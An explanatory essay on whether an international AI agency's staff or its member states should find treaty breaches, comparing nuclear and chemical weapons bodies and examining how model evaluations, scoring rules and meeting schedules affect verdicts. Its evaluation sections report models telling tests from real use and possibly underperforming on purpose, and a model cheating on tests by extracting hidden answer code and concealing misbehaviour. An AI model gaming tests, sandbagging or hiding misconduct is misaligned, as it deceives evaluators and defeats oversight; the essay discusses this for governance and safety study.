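# Should an international AI agency's expert staff, rather than its member states, decide who has broken the rules?

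## What a finding is and who makes it today

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would hold states to agreed limits on developing powerful artificial intelligence. Proposals for one often borrow from arms control, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not secretly building weapons. As of October 2026, no AI agency has the power to inspect a country's data centres or declare a government in breach of a treaty. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) assesses six arrangements for governing AI, among them the European Union's AI Act and the voluntary commitments of AI companies. Only the IAEA, which Rost included as an analogy, is built on a treaty with inspections.

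Suppose such an agency existed and its inspectors reported a forbidden training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) at a data centre. Either the inspectors or other governments could have the authority to declare the state in breach. The inspectors have seen the evidence and know how to read it, but they are unelected and work for an organisation that the accused government belongs to and helps to pay for. Other governments have more standing to make the accusation, but they also have alliances, trade interests and perhaps AI companies of their own.

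Existing agencies have a secretariat and a council. The secretariat is the permanent expert and administrative staff, led by a director-general. The council is a smaller group of member governments that makes the agency's decisions between meetings of all the members. States delegate authority to these bodies, which can then act without asking them each time. This has practical advantages. One competent staff costs less than a separate inspectorate for every country, it can work when the diplomats are not meeting, and a government will more readily admit an international official than a rival's. But the staff may reach conclusions that the states would not have reached themselves.

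States therefore keep some control when they delegate. The IAEA's council, called the Board of Governors, appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the full membership. Under Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, the Director General remains "subject to the control of the Board". The same article forbids the Director General and staff to take instructions from any source outside the agency, and each member promises not to try to influence them. So governments control the institution but promise not to interfere with individual inspectors' judgment, a promise they may not always keep.

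### The four stages

A finding is an official conclusion about facts or compliance. It has four stages: measurement, technical conclusion, determination of breach, and consequence. The differences between them are easier to see with a hypothetical treaty that limits any one training run to 10^25 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication on a chip.

Inspectors visit a data centre. From delivery records, electricity use and the machines' logs they work out that 10,000 chips spent 30 days on one model, each performing about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Thirty days come to about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is

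10,000 × (5 × 10^14) × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

That number, together with its margin of error, is the **measurement**.

The **technical conclusion** is the judgment that the evidence meets or fails a criterion in the treaty, in this case that the run went over the ceiling. If the inspectors trust their figure to within 20 per cent, the true total lies between 1.04 and 1.56 × 10^25, and the conclusion narrowly holds. If they trust it only to within 30 per cent, the bottom of the range drops to about 0.9 × 10^25, and the run may have been legal. An engineer can calculate the margin, but how sure the agency must be before it announces a conclusion is a policy choice. Unless the treaty settles that choice, whoever draws the technical conclusion also makes it.

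The **determination of breach** is the judgment that the state has failed to meet its legal obligation, and it does not follow from the arithmetic. The company may have hidden the run from its government, which shut the site down within a day of learning about it. The run may have begun before the treaty took effect, or may fall under an exemption for weather forecasting. A single run is a breach if the treaty obliges states to prevent all such runs, but may not be if it obliges them to take reasonable steps.

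The **consequence** is what follows a finding, such as an order to delete the model, the loss of voting rights, a referral to the United Nations Security Council, or sanctions.

The same stages apply when a treaty forbids models with some dangerous ability instead of training runs above a certain size. Measurement then means testing what the model can do, and a test result is much harder to interpret than a compute total.

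### How three agencies divide the work

Three treaty bodies show how states have shared out these stages so far. The IAEA checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, would create an organisation to police a ban on nuclear explosions. The treaty is not in force, but a provisional version of the organisation is already operating.

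| Stage | IAEA | OPCW | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Inspectors | Technical Secretariat, including its inspectors | Technical Secretariat, using a worldwide network of sensors |
| Technical conclusion | Secretariat, in reports to the Board | Secretariat, which takes unresolved doubts to the Executive Council | Secretariat screens events against agreed criteria; each state judges what an event was |
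| Determination of breach | Board of Governors, by a majority of those voting | Executive Council (28 of 41 votes) and the Conference of all members | Executive Council (34 of 51 votes) and the Conference of all members |
| Consequence | Board; after referral, the UN Security Council | Council asks for redress; Conference takes measures; referral to the UN | Council asks for redress; Conference takes measures; referral to the UN |

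Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must send the report to the Board. The Board, which has 35 member states, calls on the accused state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and reports the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not remedy the non-compliance within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of nuclear material and equipment.

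In the same paragraph, the drafters also gave the inspectors the responsibility of "determining whether there is compliance", so a literal reading has the staff determining compliance and the Board making the finding. The usual understanding is that the Board decides. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the agency, breaks the paragraph into steps in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* and assigns the formal finding to the Board. An IAEA guide to its safeguards describes governors first satisfying themselves "that there was a case to answer". A finding needs only a majority of those present and voting, and two-thirds of the Board is a quorum, so if 24 governors attended and none abstained, 13 could find a state in non-compliance.

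Under paragraph 19 of the agency's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, the Board can also take the same route to the United Nations when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. Otherwise, a state could avoid a finding by keeping inspectors out and limiting the evidence they could gather. The Board relied on both non-compliance and the inability to verify in its case against North Korea. The IAEA's *Report By the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), sent to all members on the Board's behalf after it met on 31 March and 1 April, covered both grounds. An AI treaty would need a similar provision for cases such as a data centre operator wiping the logs.

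Formal findings of this kind are rare. The VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to June of that year. The staff's technical conclusions, by contrast, are routine and take effect without a vote on whether they are correct. Each year the Director General sends the Board a report on safeguards in all the states under inspection. In the cover note to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the IAEA invites the governors to "take note" of the report and asks for their authority only to publish parts of it. The staff also did not need a finding by the Board to warn Iran in January 2026 that, without declarations and access, they could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted (IAEA, 2026).

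Although the staff have no vote, they can still decide a good deal because they have some control over what reaches the governors and when. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that inspectors "shall" report non-compliance and the Director General "shall" pass the report on, so in theory the process is automatic. But somebody must first decide that a discrepancy amounts to non-compliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) looked at the Board's rules of procedure, under which the Director General must urgently bring forward any fact that may require the Board's intervention, and concluded that what to report is largely at the Director General's discretion.

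IAEA inspectors report non-compliance, but the Chemical Weapons Convention uses more cautious words for its staff. Under its *Article VIII The Organization*, the OPCW's Technical Secretariat informs the Executive Council of "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties about compliance" that it has met in its verification work and could not resolve with the state concerned. The Council then considers the case, consults the accused state and may ask it to redress the situation within a set time. The Council can also inform all the parties, take the matter to the Conference or recommend measures to it. In cases of particular gravity and urgency, it must go straight to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Conference reviews compliance and takes the measures needed to restore it.

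To decide a matter of substance, the OPCW's Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, present or not, which is 28 of 41. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, but a nervous government is much more comfortable casting it. At the IAEA, abstentions are not counted. Two agencies with the same formal division between staff and council can therefore differ a lot in how hard it is to pass a finding.

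The division of work between staff and member states can also change. Article VIII allows the Conference and the Council to give the Secretariat functions beyond those in the treaty, and the Conference has since asked the staff to identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria.

The test-ban treaty restricts its staff the most, although they may well have the best instruments. Its monitoring network had 307 certified facilities by September 2025, according to a declaration reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). Seismometers, underwater microphones, infrasound detectors and samplers of airborne radioactivity send their readings to an International Data Centre inside the Secretariat. Analysts there locate each event and apply standard screening criteria to set aside those that look like earthquakes or ordinary industrial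 blasts. Their published bulletin gives a numerical score for how well each event meets the criteria. The staff can report an event's coordinates and magnitude, and that it was not screened out as natural. But under paragraph 18 of Part I of the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" remain with the states, so governments decide whether to call it a nuclear test.

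The rest of the design follows from that reservation. Every government needs the evidence if it is to judge for itself, so under Article IV of the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) the Secretariat must give all parties equal access to all the data, raw and processed. A state may give the data centre its own screening criteria and have them applied automatically. It may also ask for expert help in identifying the source of a particular event. The analysis then counts as the product of the state that asked, even though international staff did the work, and all other parties may see it. Without help, the right to judge would mean little to countries that have no seismologists of their own, and the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), runs a programme named National Data Centres for All to build up each signatory's capacity to analyse the data.

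It is uncertain how well this arrangement would work in a disputed case. By March 2026, 178 states had ratified the treaty, but it cannot enter into force until 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine of them still have not. The Executive Council and the Conference, which would weigh a contested event, do not exist yet.

### Why states keep the accusation for themselves

The three treaties differ in detail, but under each one the staff measure, do some or most of the technical judging, and then leave governments to decide whether there was a breach and what the consequence should be. The simplest explanation is that governments have to carry out the consequence. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that the IAEA cannot itself take action against a violator; it supplies information to the Security Council and to member states.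 If the Security Council then imposes sanctions, each country has to apply them at home. A government that will lose export orders over an embargo wants a say in whether the process leading to one begins.

That explains why governments control the consequences of a breach. They also control the determination of breach because the one leads to the other. Once the IAEA's Board finds non-compliance, it "shall" report it to the Security Council. A governor who believes that a state is guilty but wants to allow another three months for quiet talks cannot safely vote for the finding and against the referral, so it is easier to hold back the finding. The Board has some flexibility, because the Statute sets no deadline for the report and Goldschmidt describes the closing steps as ones that the Board may take one after another or all at once. Still, governments have a standing reason to treat a legal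 question as a diplomatic one. Treaty drafters could weaken that reason by making the referral optional. The determination would then matter less and might be easier to leave to experts.

Sovereignty is also a factor. The IAEA Statute requires "due observance of the sovereign rights of States", and verification under the test-ban treaty must be based on full respect for state sovereignty. A government can probably accept a verdict more easily from a council on which it, or a friendly neighbour, will sometimes have a seat. The staff may also prefer to leave the verdict to member states, because inspectors need the accused state to keep letting them in, and publicly pronouncing a government guilty may make their next visit harder to arrange.

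These reasons all concern consent and enforcement, not whether councils are better at establishing facts. They therefore matter a great deal in deciding what to do about a violation, but very little in determining whether a figure of 1.3 × 10^25 exceeds a limit of 10^25.

### What AI might change

The case for giving an AI secretariat more authority is that only specialists may be able to tell whether a model is dangerous, and that a developer can train and release one before diplomats meet. Wasil and colleagues, who studied five security agreements, lean this way. They expect rapid advances in AI to require governance that adapts quickly and governing bodies with strong technical expertise. But a council could listen to its experts and still overrule them, and the study leaves for future work which decisions an AI institution should make and how. The drafters of two proposed AI treaties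 have tried to answer those questions.

The argument from difficulty also has a weak point. Rost observes that oversight assumes an overseer who can evaluate what they oversee, and that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour during it. This is as much a reason to doubt the secretariat as a council of ambassadors, because the secretariat's measurements might be wrong in ways that its own scientists cannot see. Its staff may be better able to judge than the diplomats, but still not able enough to deserve the final decision.

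Three objections stand against a stronger staff even if its science is good.

- **Sovereignty:** a state consents to the rules it signed, and officials who interpret those rules can stretch them without asking it, which is the complaint about the agency's reports on Iran in Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012).
- **Legitimacy:** a body has the right to decide, on the standard that Rost applies, only if it can justify its decisions with reasons accessible to the people they bind, and a judgment that only a few hundred specialists can follow may fail that test.
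- **Capture:** an AI secretariat would probably have to hire from the companies and countries it polices, and might come to see things their way.

The objections apply more strongly to some of the four stages than to others. A government can hardly claim that an accurate count of chips in a building it has agreed to open harms its sovereignty, but a ruling that it broke the law affects its sovereignty directly. Capture can begin well before the ruling, with the choice of which logs to request.

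## Whether diplomats can judge a model evaluation

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. If a treaty banned models above some level of ability, most disputes would depend on evaluations, and the governments on the council would have to decide how far to trust them. Their delegates would mostly be diplomats, who can read a score as easily as anyone else. But the score depends on choices made by the people who run the test, and some of those choices can determine whether a model is over the legal limit.

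### How testers arrive at a score

Testers start by choosing tasks. They usually cannot test the ability they fear directly, because letting a model try to take down a real power grid, for example, would be too dangerous. Instead they use a benchmark, a standard set of problems with fixed marking, and assume that a model that does well on the problems would do well at the real thing. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) doubt that assumption in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI that drew on more than 100 experts. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or how risky a model will be in practice (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*).

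Even specialists can rely on a benchmark with serious faults, which an outsider would probably not expect. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks, 731 of them public, taken from the histories of software projects. A model has to write code that passes hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as the replacement for an older benchmark that had become unreliable. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, also switched to it, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. OpenAI then audited the tasks, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, estimates that about 30 per cent of them are broken and retracts the recommendation.

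Some of the tests reject correct solutions because they require details missing from the prompt. Some prompts omit requirements or point towards the wrong behaviour, and some tests check so little that incomplete work passes. These faults push scores both up and down, so adding a few points would not correct for them. Reviewers also disagreed about how many tasks were broken. Software engineers, five to a task, marked 249, while AI agents supervised by a researcher marked 200. In eight months the best models had gone from passing 23.3 per cent of the public tasks to passing 80.3 per cent. If only about 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, some of those passes must have been on broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were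 copying solutions from the projects' own records.

Testers also depend on the developer for access to the model. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit group that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let METR use the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and read the model's raw written reasoning. A model with safeguards may refuse a dangerous request that it could easily carry out. A tester who has only the public version records a refusal, which a delegate may well take for inability. Even with its broader access, METR worked through OpenAI's remote interface. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that some methods of checking whether a model is being honest need readings from inside the model. Outsiders can use these methods on a closed model only if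 the developer gives them deeper access. The same report finds that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. They can rewrite the instructions, allow more attempts or pay for more computing time. If they do too little of this, a capable model gets a low score that looks just like a weak model's. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes puzzle benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a player must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the foundation's results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before acting. On the foundation's standard set-up, Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low effort and 62.7 per cent at the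 maximum. With reasoning effort set to "none" it scored 35.2 per cent, about twice its score at low effort, so testers cannot assume that a higher setting will always produce a better result.

A model may also deliberately underperform in a test. In research that Rost cites, models detected evaluations with up to 80 per cent accuracy, and the United Nations panel warns that they could then lower their scores on tests of dangerous abilities, either on their own or because a person told them to. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and was somewhat reassured because the misbehaviour was obvious enough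 for OpenAI to catch and report. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A delegate who had not heard this reasoning would almost certainly find a clean report reassuring.

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it the task, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers between steps. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the adapter. The adapter mattered more than the reasoning setting, since Astra scored 96.7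 per cent in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none".

Both scores are correct. The standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same conditions, while the adapter shows how well one model performs with the tools its maker built for it. For an agency worried about danger, the adapter is probably the better guide, because a malicious user would have the same tools. But an agency that has to treat states equally would want every model to face the same test. A score of 99.9 per cent is also so close to the maximum that the benchmark could not distinguish Astra from a much stronger successor.

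Results of this kind are easy to mix up. The comparison that spread in September set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage, written by people who follow AI for a living, made the same mistake. Sol's score also understated what Sol could do. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that retaining the model's reasoning and compressing its conversations tripled the result.

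### One model and a limit of 24 hours

The remaining steps are scoring, estimating statistical uncertainty and comparing the result with a threshold. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on these steps.

METR measures a model's time horizon at a chosen success rate, here 50 per cent. A horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours. It does not measure how long the model can run, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR tests the model on more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to an entire day according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR then uses the model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which its chance of success falls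 to half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the problem. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR had to decide how to score these attempts, and it calculated the horizon in three ways.

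Suppose that a treaty banned any model with a 50 per cent time horizon above 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | Position against a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Under, though the interval includes 24 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Over, though the interval includes 24 |
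| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given | Over, but far outside the range METR considers reliable |

On the best estimate alone, Sol is legal under METR's standard rule and illegal under the other two. The standard rule counts a stolen answer as a failure, which is reasonable because the model has not done the task. But a treaty about dangerous abilities might be aimed at precisely those models that can find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system, as Sol had just done. Counting the theft as a success is also flawed, because stealing an answer doesn't prove that the model could have worked it out. Leaving the attempts out avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so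 the testers may partly have caused the behaviour they then had to score.

A confidence interval shows how much the result might vary because the testers used a limited number of tasks and attempts. Both intervals in the table include 24 hours. By a rough calculation that treats the error as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that Sol's horizon exceeds 24 hours is about one in eight if METR counts cheating as failure and about nine in ten if it discards the cheating attempts. Neither figure allows for the possibility that the scoring rule is wrong.

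The verdict then depends on who carries the burden of proof. If the agency must show with 95 per cent confidence that Sol is over the limit, it fails under both scoring rules, and Sol stays legal. If the state must show with the same confidence that Sol is under the limit, it also fails under both, and Sol is illegal. The scoring rule decides the case only if the treaty sets a standard in between, such as "more likely than not". Delegates could easily spend a whole meeting on the cheating and overlook the burden of proof, which matters more.

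Better testing would narrow the intervals, but probably not by enough to solve the problem. In an earlier evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was almost five times the bottom. A 24-hour limit is also at least as long as the longest tasks in METR's set, so any estimate near it involves some extrapolation. Drafters who wanted a workable limit would have to set it within the range the tests can measure and write the margin of error into the treaty.

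METR did not regard any of its three numbers as a robust measurement. It instead inferred from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety rules. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert's overall judgment, made because the measurement had failed, and it rests partly on information from the company whose model was being tested. OpenAI also had to approve the published text. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A council that received a report like this would have no reliable number to check, so it would have to decide whether to trust METR.

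### What expertise can settle

A specialist could explain any one of these choices to an ambassador in half an hour, so the better argument for leaving the technical conclusion to the staff concerns motives. Many ways of testing a model are defensible, and they produce very different results, so a government can pick one that suits it. In the Sol case, the accused state would cite 11.3 hours and its rivals would cite 71 or 270, each with a respectable reason. If delegates choose the scoring rule after they have seen the numbers, they will probably vote with their allies and present the result as science. A staff that had fixed its method in advance and applied it to every country's models would at least be consistent. It would also know to ask questions that a delegate might miss, such as which harness the testers used.

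This argument is strong, especially for the early steps. Those steps establish whether the testers had the right version of the model, whether a task is broken and whether the model saw the answers during training. These are questions of fact, and a vote by governments would not help answer them.

The argument is weaker where the experts are unreliable. Specialists recommended SWE-bench Pro and had to withdraw the recommendation within five months. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly, lists the evaluation gap among several that "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim". Diplomats would not necessarily have done better, but a staff with the final word could have banned or cleared a model based on a benchmark that it dropped the following summer. The agency would therefore need a way to reopen technical conclusions, and states are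 more likely to use it if they have kept part of the decision for themselves.

Whether to demand 95 per cent confidence before calling a model illegal depends on how bad it would be to ban a harmless model compared with missing a dangerous one. A country that hopes to get cheap medical advice from the model and a country that fears a cyberattack will weigh those errors differently, and neither is making a technical mistake. Setting the limit itself also involves a judgement about risk. The United Nations panel lists the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It says that AI is lowering the expertise needed, but that the size of the risk remains poorly understood. Scientists who cannot say where the danger begins can advise on a limit, but somebody else has to accept the risk of setting it too high or too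 low.

States could make these choices in the treaty and leave the staff to apply them. That would answer much of the objection, because the staff would be following instructions about risk that governments had agreed on before they knew whose model was in trouble. But the instructions would go out of date. A treaty that specified how to score ordinary failures but did not mention cheating would have left open the most important choice in the Sol case. Someone has to fill such gaps, and if the staff do it alone, they will still be deciding how much risk is acceptable.

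Defenders of councils can also point to experience that diplomats can reach a decision on evidence they could not have produced themselves. The IAEA's Board did so in June 2025 when it found Iran in breach, though by Rost's account this came years after the underlying violations. The OPCW's Executive Council likewise has to judge evidence about chemicals that it could not have produced.

It is less clear how far the comparison applies to AI. Nuclear inspectors count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and Rost points out that an inspector does not have to be as capable as a centrifuge to count it. Another laboratory can usually repeat a physical measurement and should get about the same answer. But two competent teams can test the same AI model and get scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent because they set up the test harness differently. Tests can also show that a model has an ability but cannot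 prove that it lacks one, so a report that clears a model is always weaker evidence than one that finds a violation. The nuclear and chemical cases are good evidence that councils can use technical findings when specialists broadly agree, but much weaker evidence that councils can choose between specialists who disagree.

### Advice for a council that keeps the decision

If governments keep the power to draw the technical conclusion, or at least the right to reject it, their delegates will need advice from people who do not work for the secretariat. Three kinds of adviser are available, and they would help different countries.

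#### National institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models, and a delegate could ask the institute at home whether the agency's evaluation is sound. A government is likely to trust its own scientists more than an international official, and a second team might catch an error that the first missed. According to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, there was growing agreement on core principles of evaluation at a meeting of the institutes' international network in San Diego. But the members did not agree on how flexible the templates for evaluators' reports should be. They also left open how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and surrounding software, instead of the model alone, which looks like a serious omission given the two Astra scores.

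The institutes' powers are also weak. The British institute depends on companies' goodwill, and Rost notes that if a company refuses to let it see a model before release, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. Such an institute could comment on the agency's methods but might not be able to repeat the test. A treaty could solve this by giving national experts the right to examine the same model under the same conditions as the agency's staff.

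A harder problem is that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the United Nations panel. The panel also counts 118 countries, mainly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. On a council with rotating members, many delegates would have to rely on an ally's institute. The best-equipped institutes are likely to belong to the states with the most at stake, and the United States already evaluates Chinese models. Under the test-ban treaty, international staff analyse an event for any state that asks, and the same arrangement would work here. A delegate from a small country could ask the secretariat to recalculate a result under a different scoring rule, but the answer would still come from the staff whose work the delegate wanted to check.

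#### A standing scientific panel

A permanent panel of independent scientists could serve every member equally. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and the United States and China have two members each.

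The panel published its first assessment, a preliminary report, on 1 July 2026, and a comprehensive one is due in 2027. The United Nations (2026) announced that the findings would be presented to governments in Geneva the following week. The panel concluded that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Its six reasons include that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, that models memorise published answers, and that many benchmarks have become too easy. It recommended tests in which models act in changing environments, more research into what happens inside models, and monitoring after release. It also wants evaluators to test the deployed system, including its tools and users. A delegate who had read those few pages would know to ask about most of the problems in the Sol and Astra cases.

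The panel could not have told the delegate whether Sol was over the limit. Its job is to synthesise existing research in one annual report, with shorter briefs on particular themes, and the UN General Assembly requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Assembly's resolution gives the panel no power to test a model, demand data from a company or judge whether a state has kept its promises. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. Military uses of AI are outside its mandate, so it could not advise on some of the cases that would worry a security council most. Its secretariat support must come from existing UN resources, although governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions.

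An AI treaty could set up a panel with a stronger mandate, including the right to see the evidence in a disputed case and report on it within weeks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that the UN panel's working groups report every six months, with special reports on timely topics. This arrangement would suit a treaty body better than an annual survey, since the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro went from difficult to largely beaten in eight months.

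The UN's scientific panel on AI is only advisory, but a US representative still objected to it, saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", according to the Inquirer. The representative also complained that the selection of members was not transparent. The objection suggests that Washington would fight much harder against a panel that could review evidence about an American model. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report leaves unresolved how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates the independence that gives it its value.

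#### Published methods and dissents

The easiest way to help delegates would be a rule on what the agency's staff must include in their reports. METR published its result under all three treatments of cheating and explained why it trusted none of them. ARC Prize will now report scores from both harnesses, with the conditions clearly labelled. An agency could likewise give the council a table of results under each reasonable method, with the intervals, and state which choices change the verdict. Delegates could then see that a model is over the limit under one method and below it under another, without having to understand how a harness works.

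If the agency published the tasks, developers' models could memorise the answers, which is why evaluators increasingly keep their data private, as the United Nations panel notes. Publishing detailed instructions for drawing a dangerous ability out of a model would also help people who wanted to misuse it. So the agency would probably have to publish its scoring rules and software settings but show the tasks only to national experts who had agreed to keep them secret. Countries without such experts would again have to trust what others told them.

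Reports should also record disagreement among the staff. The UN panel states that its members broadly agree with the report but that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". That wording makes it possible for 40 scientists to agree, but readers cannot tell who disagreed about what. This hardly matters in a yearly survey, but in a case against a particular state the disagreement may be the most useful thing in the file. OpenAI published both counts from its audit of SWE-bench Pro, 27.4 and 34.1 per cent, so readers could see that the reviewers agreed the benchmark was faulty but differed over how faulty it was. A council could learn the same sort of thing from a dissent signed by two inspectors. The accused government would certainly quote the dissent, but its own specialists would probably have found the weak point anyway, and the council is better off hearing about it from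 the staff first.

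## Whether council meetings are too slow for AI

A council can act on the staff's report only when it meets. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) make a similar point after comparing inspections under 33 arms control treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedures date from 1997 and still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

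These worries concern writing and revising rules. States could address them by letting the staff update the test procedures, without giving the staff any say in who has broken the treaty. The problem for a council that judges violations is instead the delay between an event and the meeting that deals with it.

### How long a case waits for a meeting

The IAEA's Board generally meets in March, June and November and twice in September, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors* page. The Executive Council of the OPCW, the chemical weapons body, holds three regular sessions a year, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page, and these can be far apart. The 110th session took a decision on 8 October 2025 (OPCW, 2026), and the next session opened five months later, on 10 March 2026 (OPCW, *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council*, 2026).

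The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, has a council of 36 states that works more like a parliament. Committees prepare the business, and the council then meets several times within a couple of weeks. Its president sets the dates. *Calendar of Meetings for the 237th Session of the Council* (Onuma, 2026) schedules one meeting on 18 February and six between 23 March and 2 April. ICAO's *Archived Meetings and Events* lists meetings on 15 May and on 15, 17 and 19 June. *Calendar of Meetings for the 239th Session of the Council* (Onuma, 2026) schedules one meeting on 6 October and six between 2 and 13 November.

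If an event is equally likely to happen on any day, its average wait is half the gap between meetings. Four evenly spaced meetings a year leave gaps of 365 ÷ 4, or about 91 days, so the average wait is about 46 days and the longest about 91. Uneven spacing makes the average worse, because more events fall into the long gaps. For gaps of g₁, g₂ and so on that add up to a year,

average wait = (g₁² + g₂² + …) ÷ (2 × 365).

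The gaps between the IAEA Board's meetings are roughly 95, 90, 15, 60 and 105 days, so a case that arises on a random date waits about 44 days on average for the next meeting. The Board's fifth meeting barely shortens the wait compared with a quarterly council, because two of the five fall in the same month.

| Council | Regular meetings | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced quarterly council | 4 a year | 46 days | 91 days |
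| IAEA Board | 5 a year, two in September | About 44 days | About 105 days |
| OPCW Executive Council | 3 sessions a year | At least 61 days | About 150 days |
| ICAO Council | 3 sessions a year, several meetings in each | About 36 days | About 110 days |

The ICAO figures assume that its June session ended on the 19th and that 2027 will follow the same pattern.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) both estimate that the best models' time horizons double about every four months. At that rate, horizons would be about 1.3 times as long after the average wait for a quarterly council meeting, 1.7 times as long after the longest wait, and 2.3 times as long after the OPCW's five-month gap.

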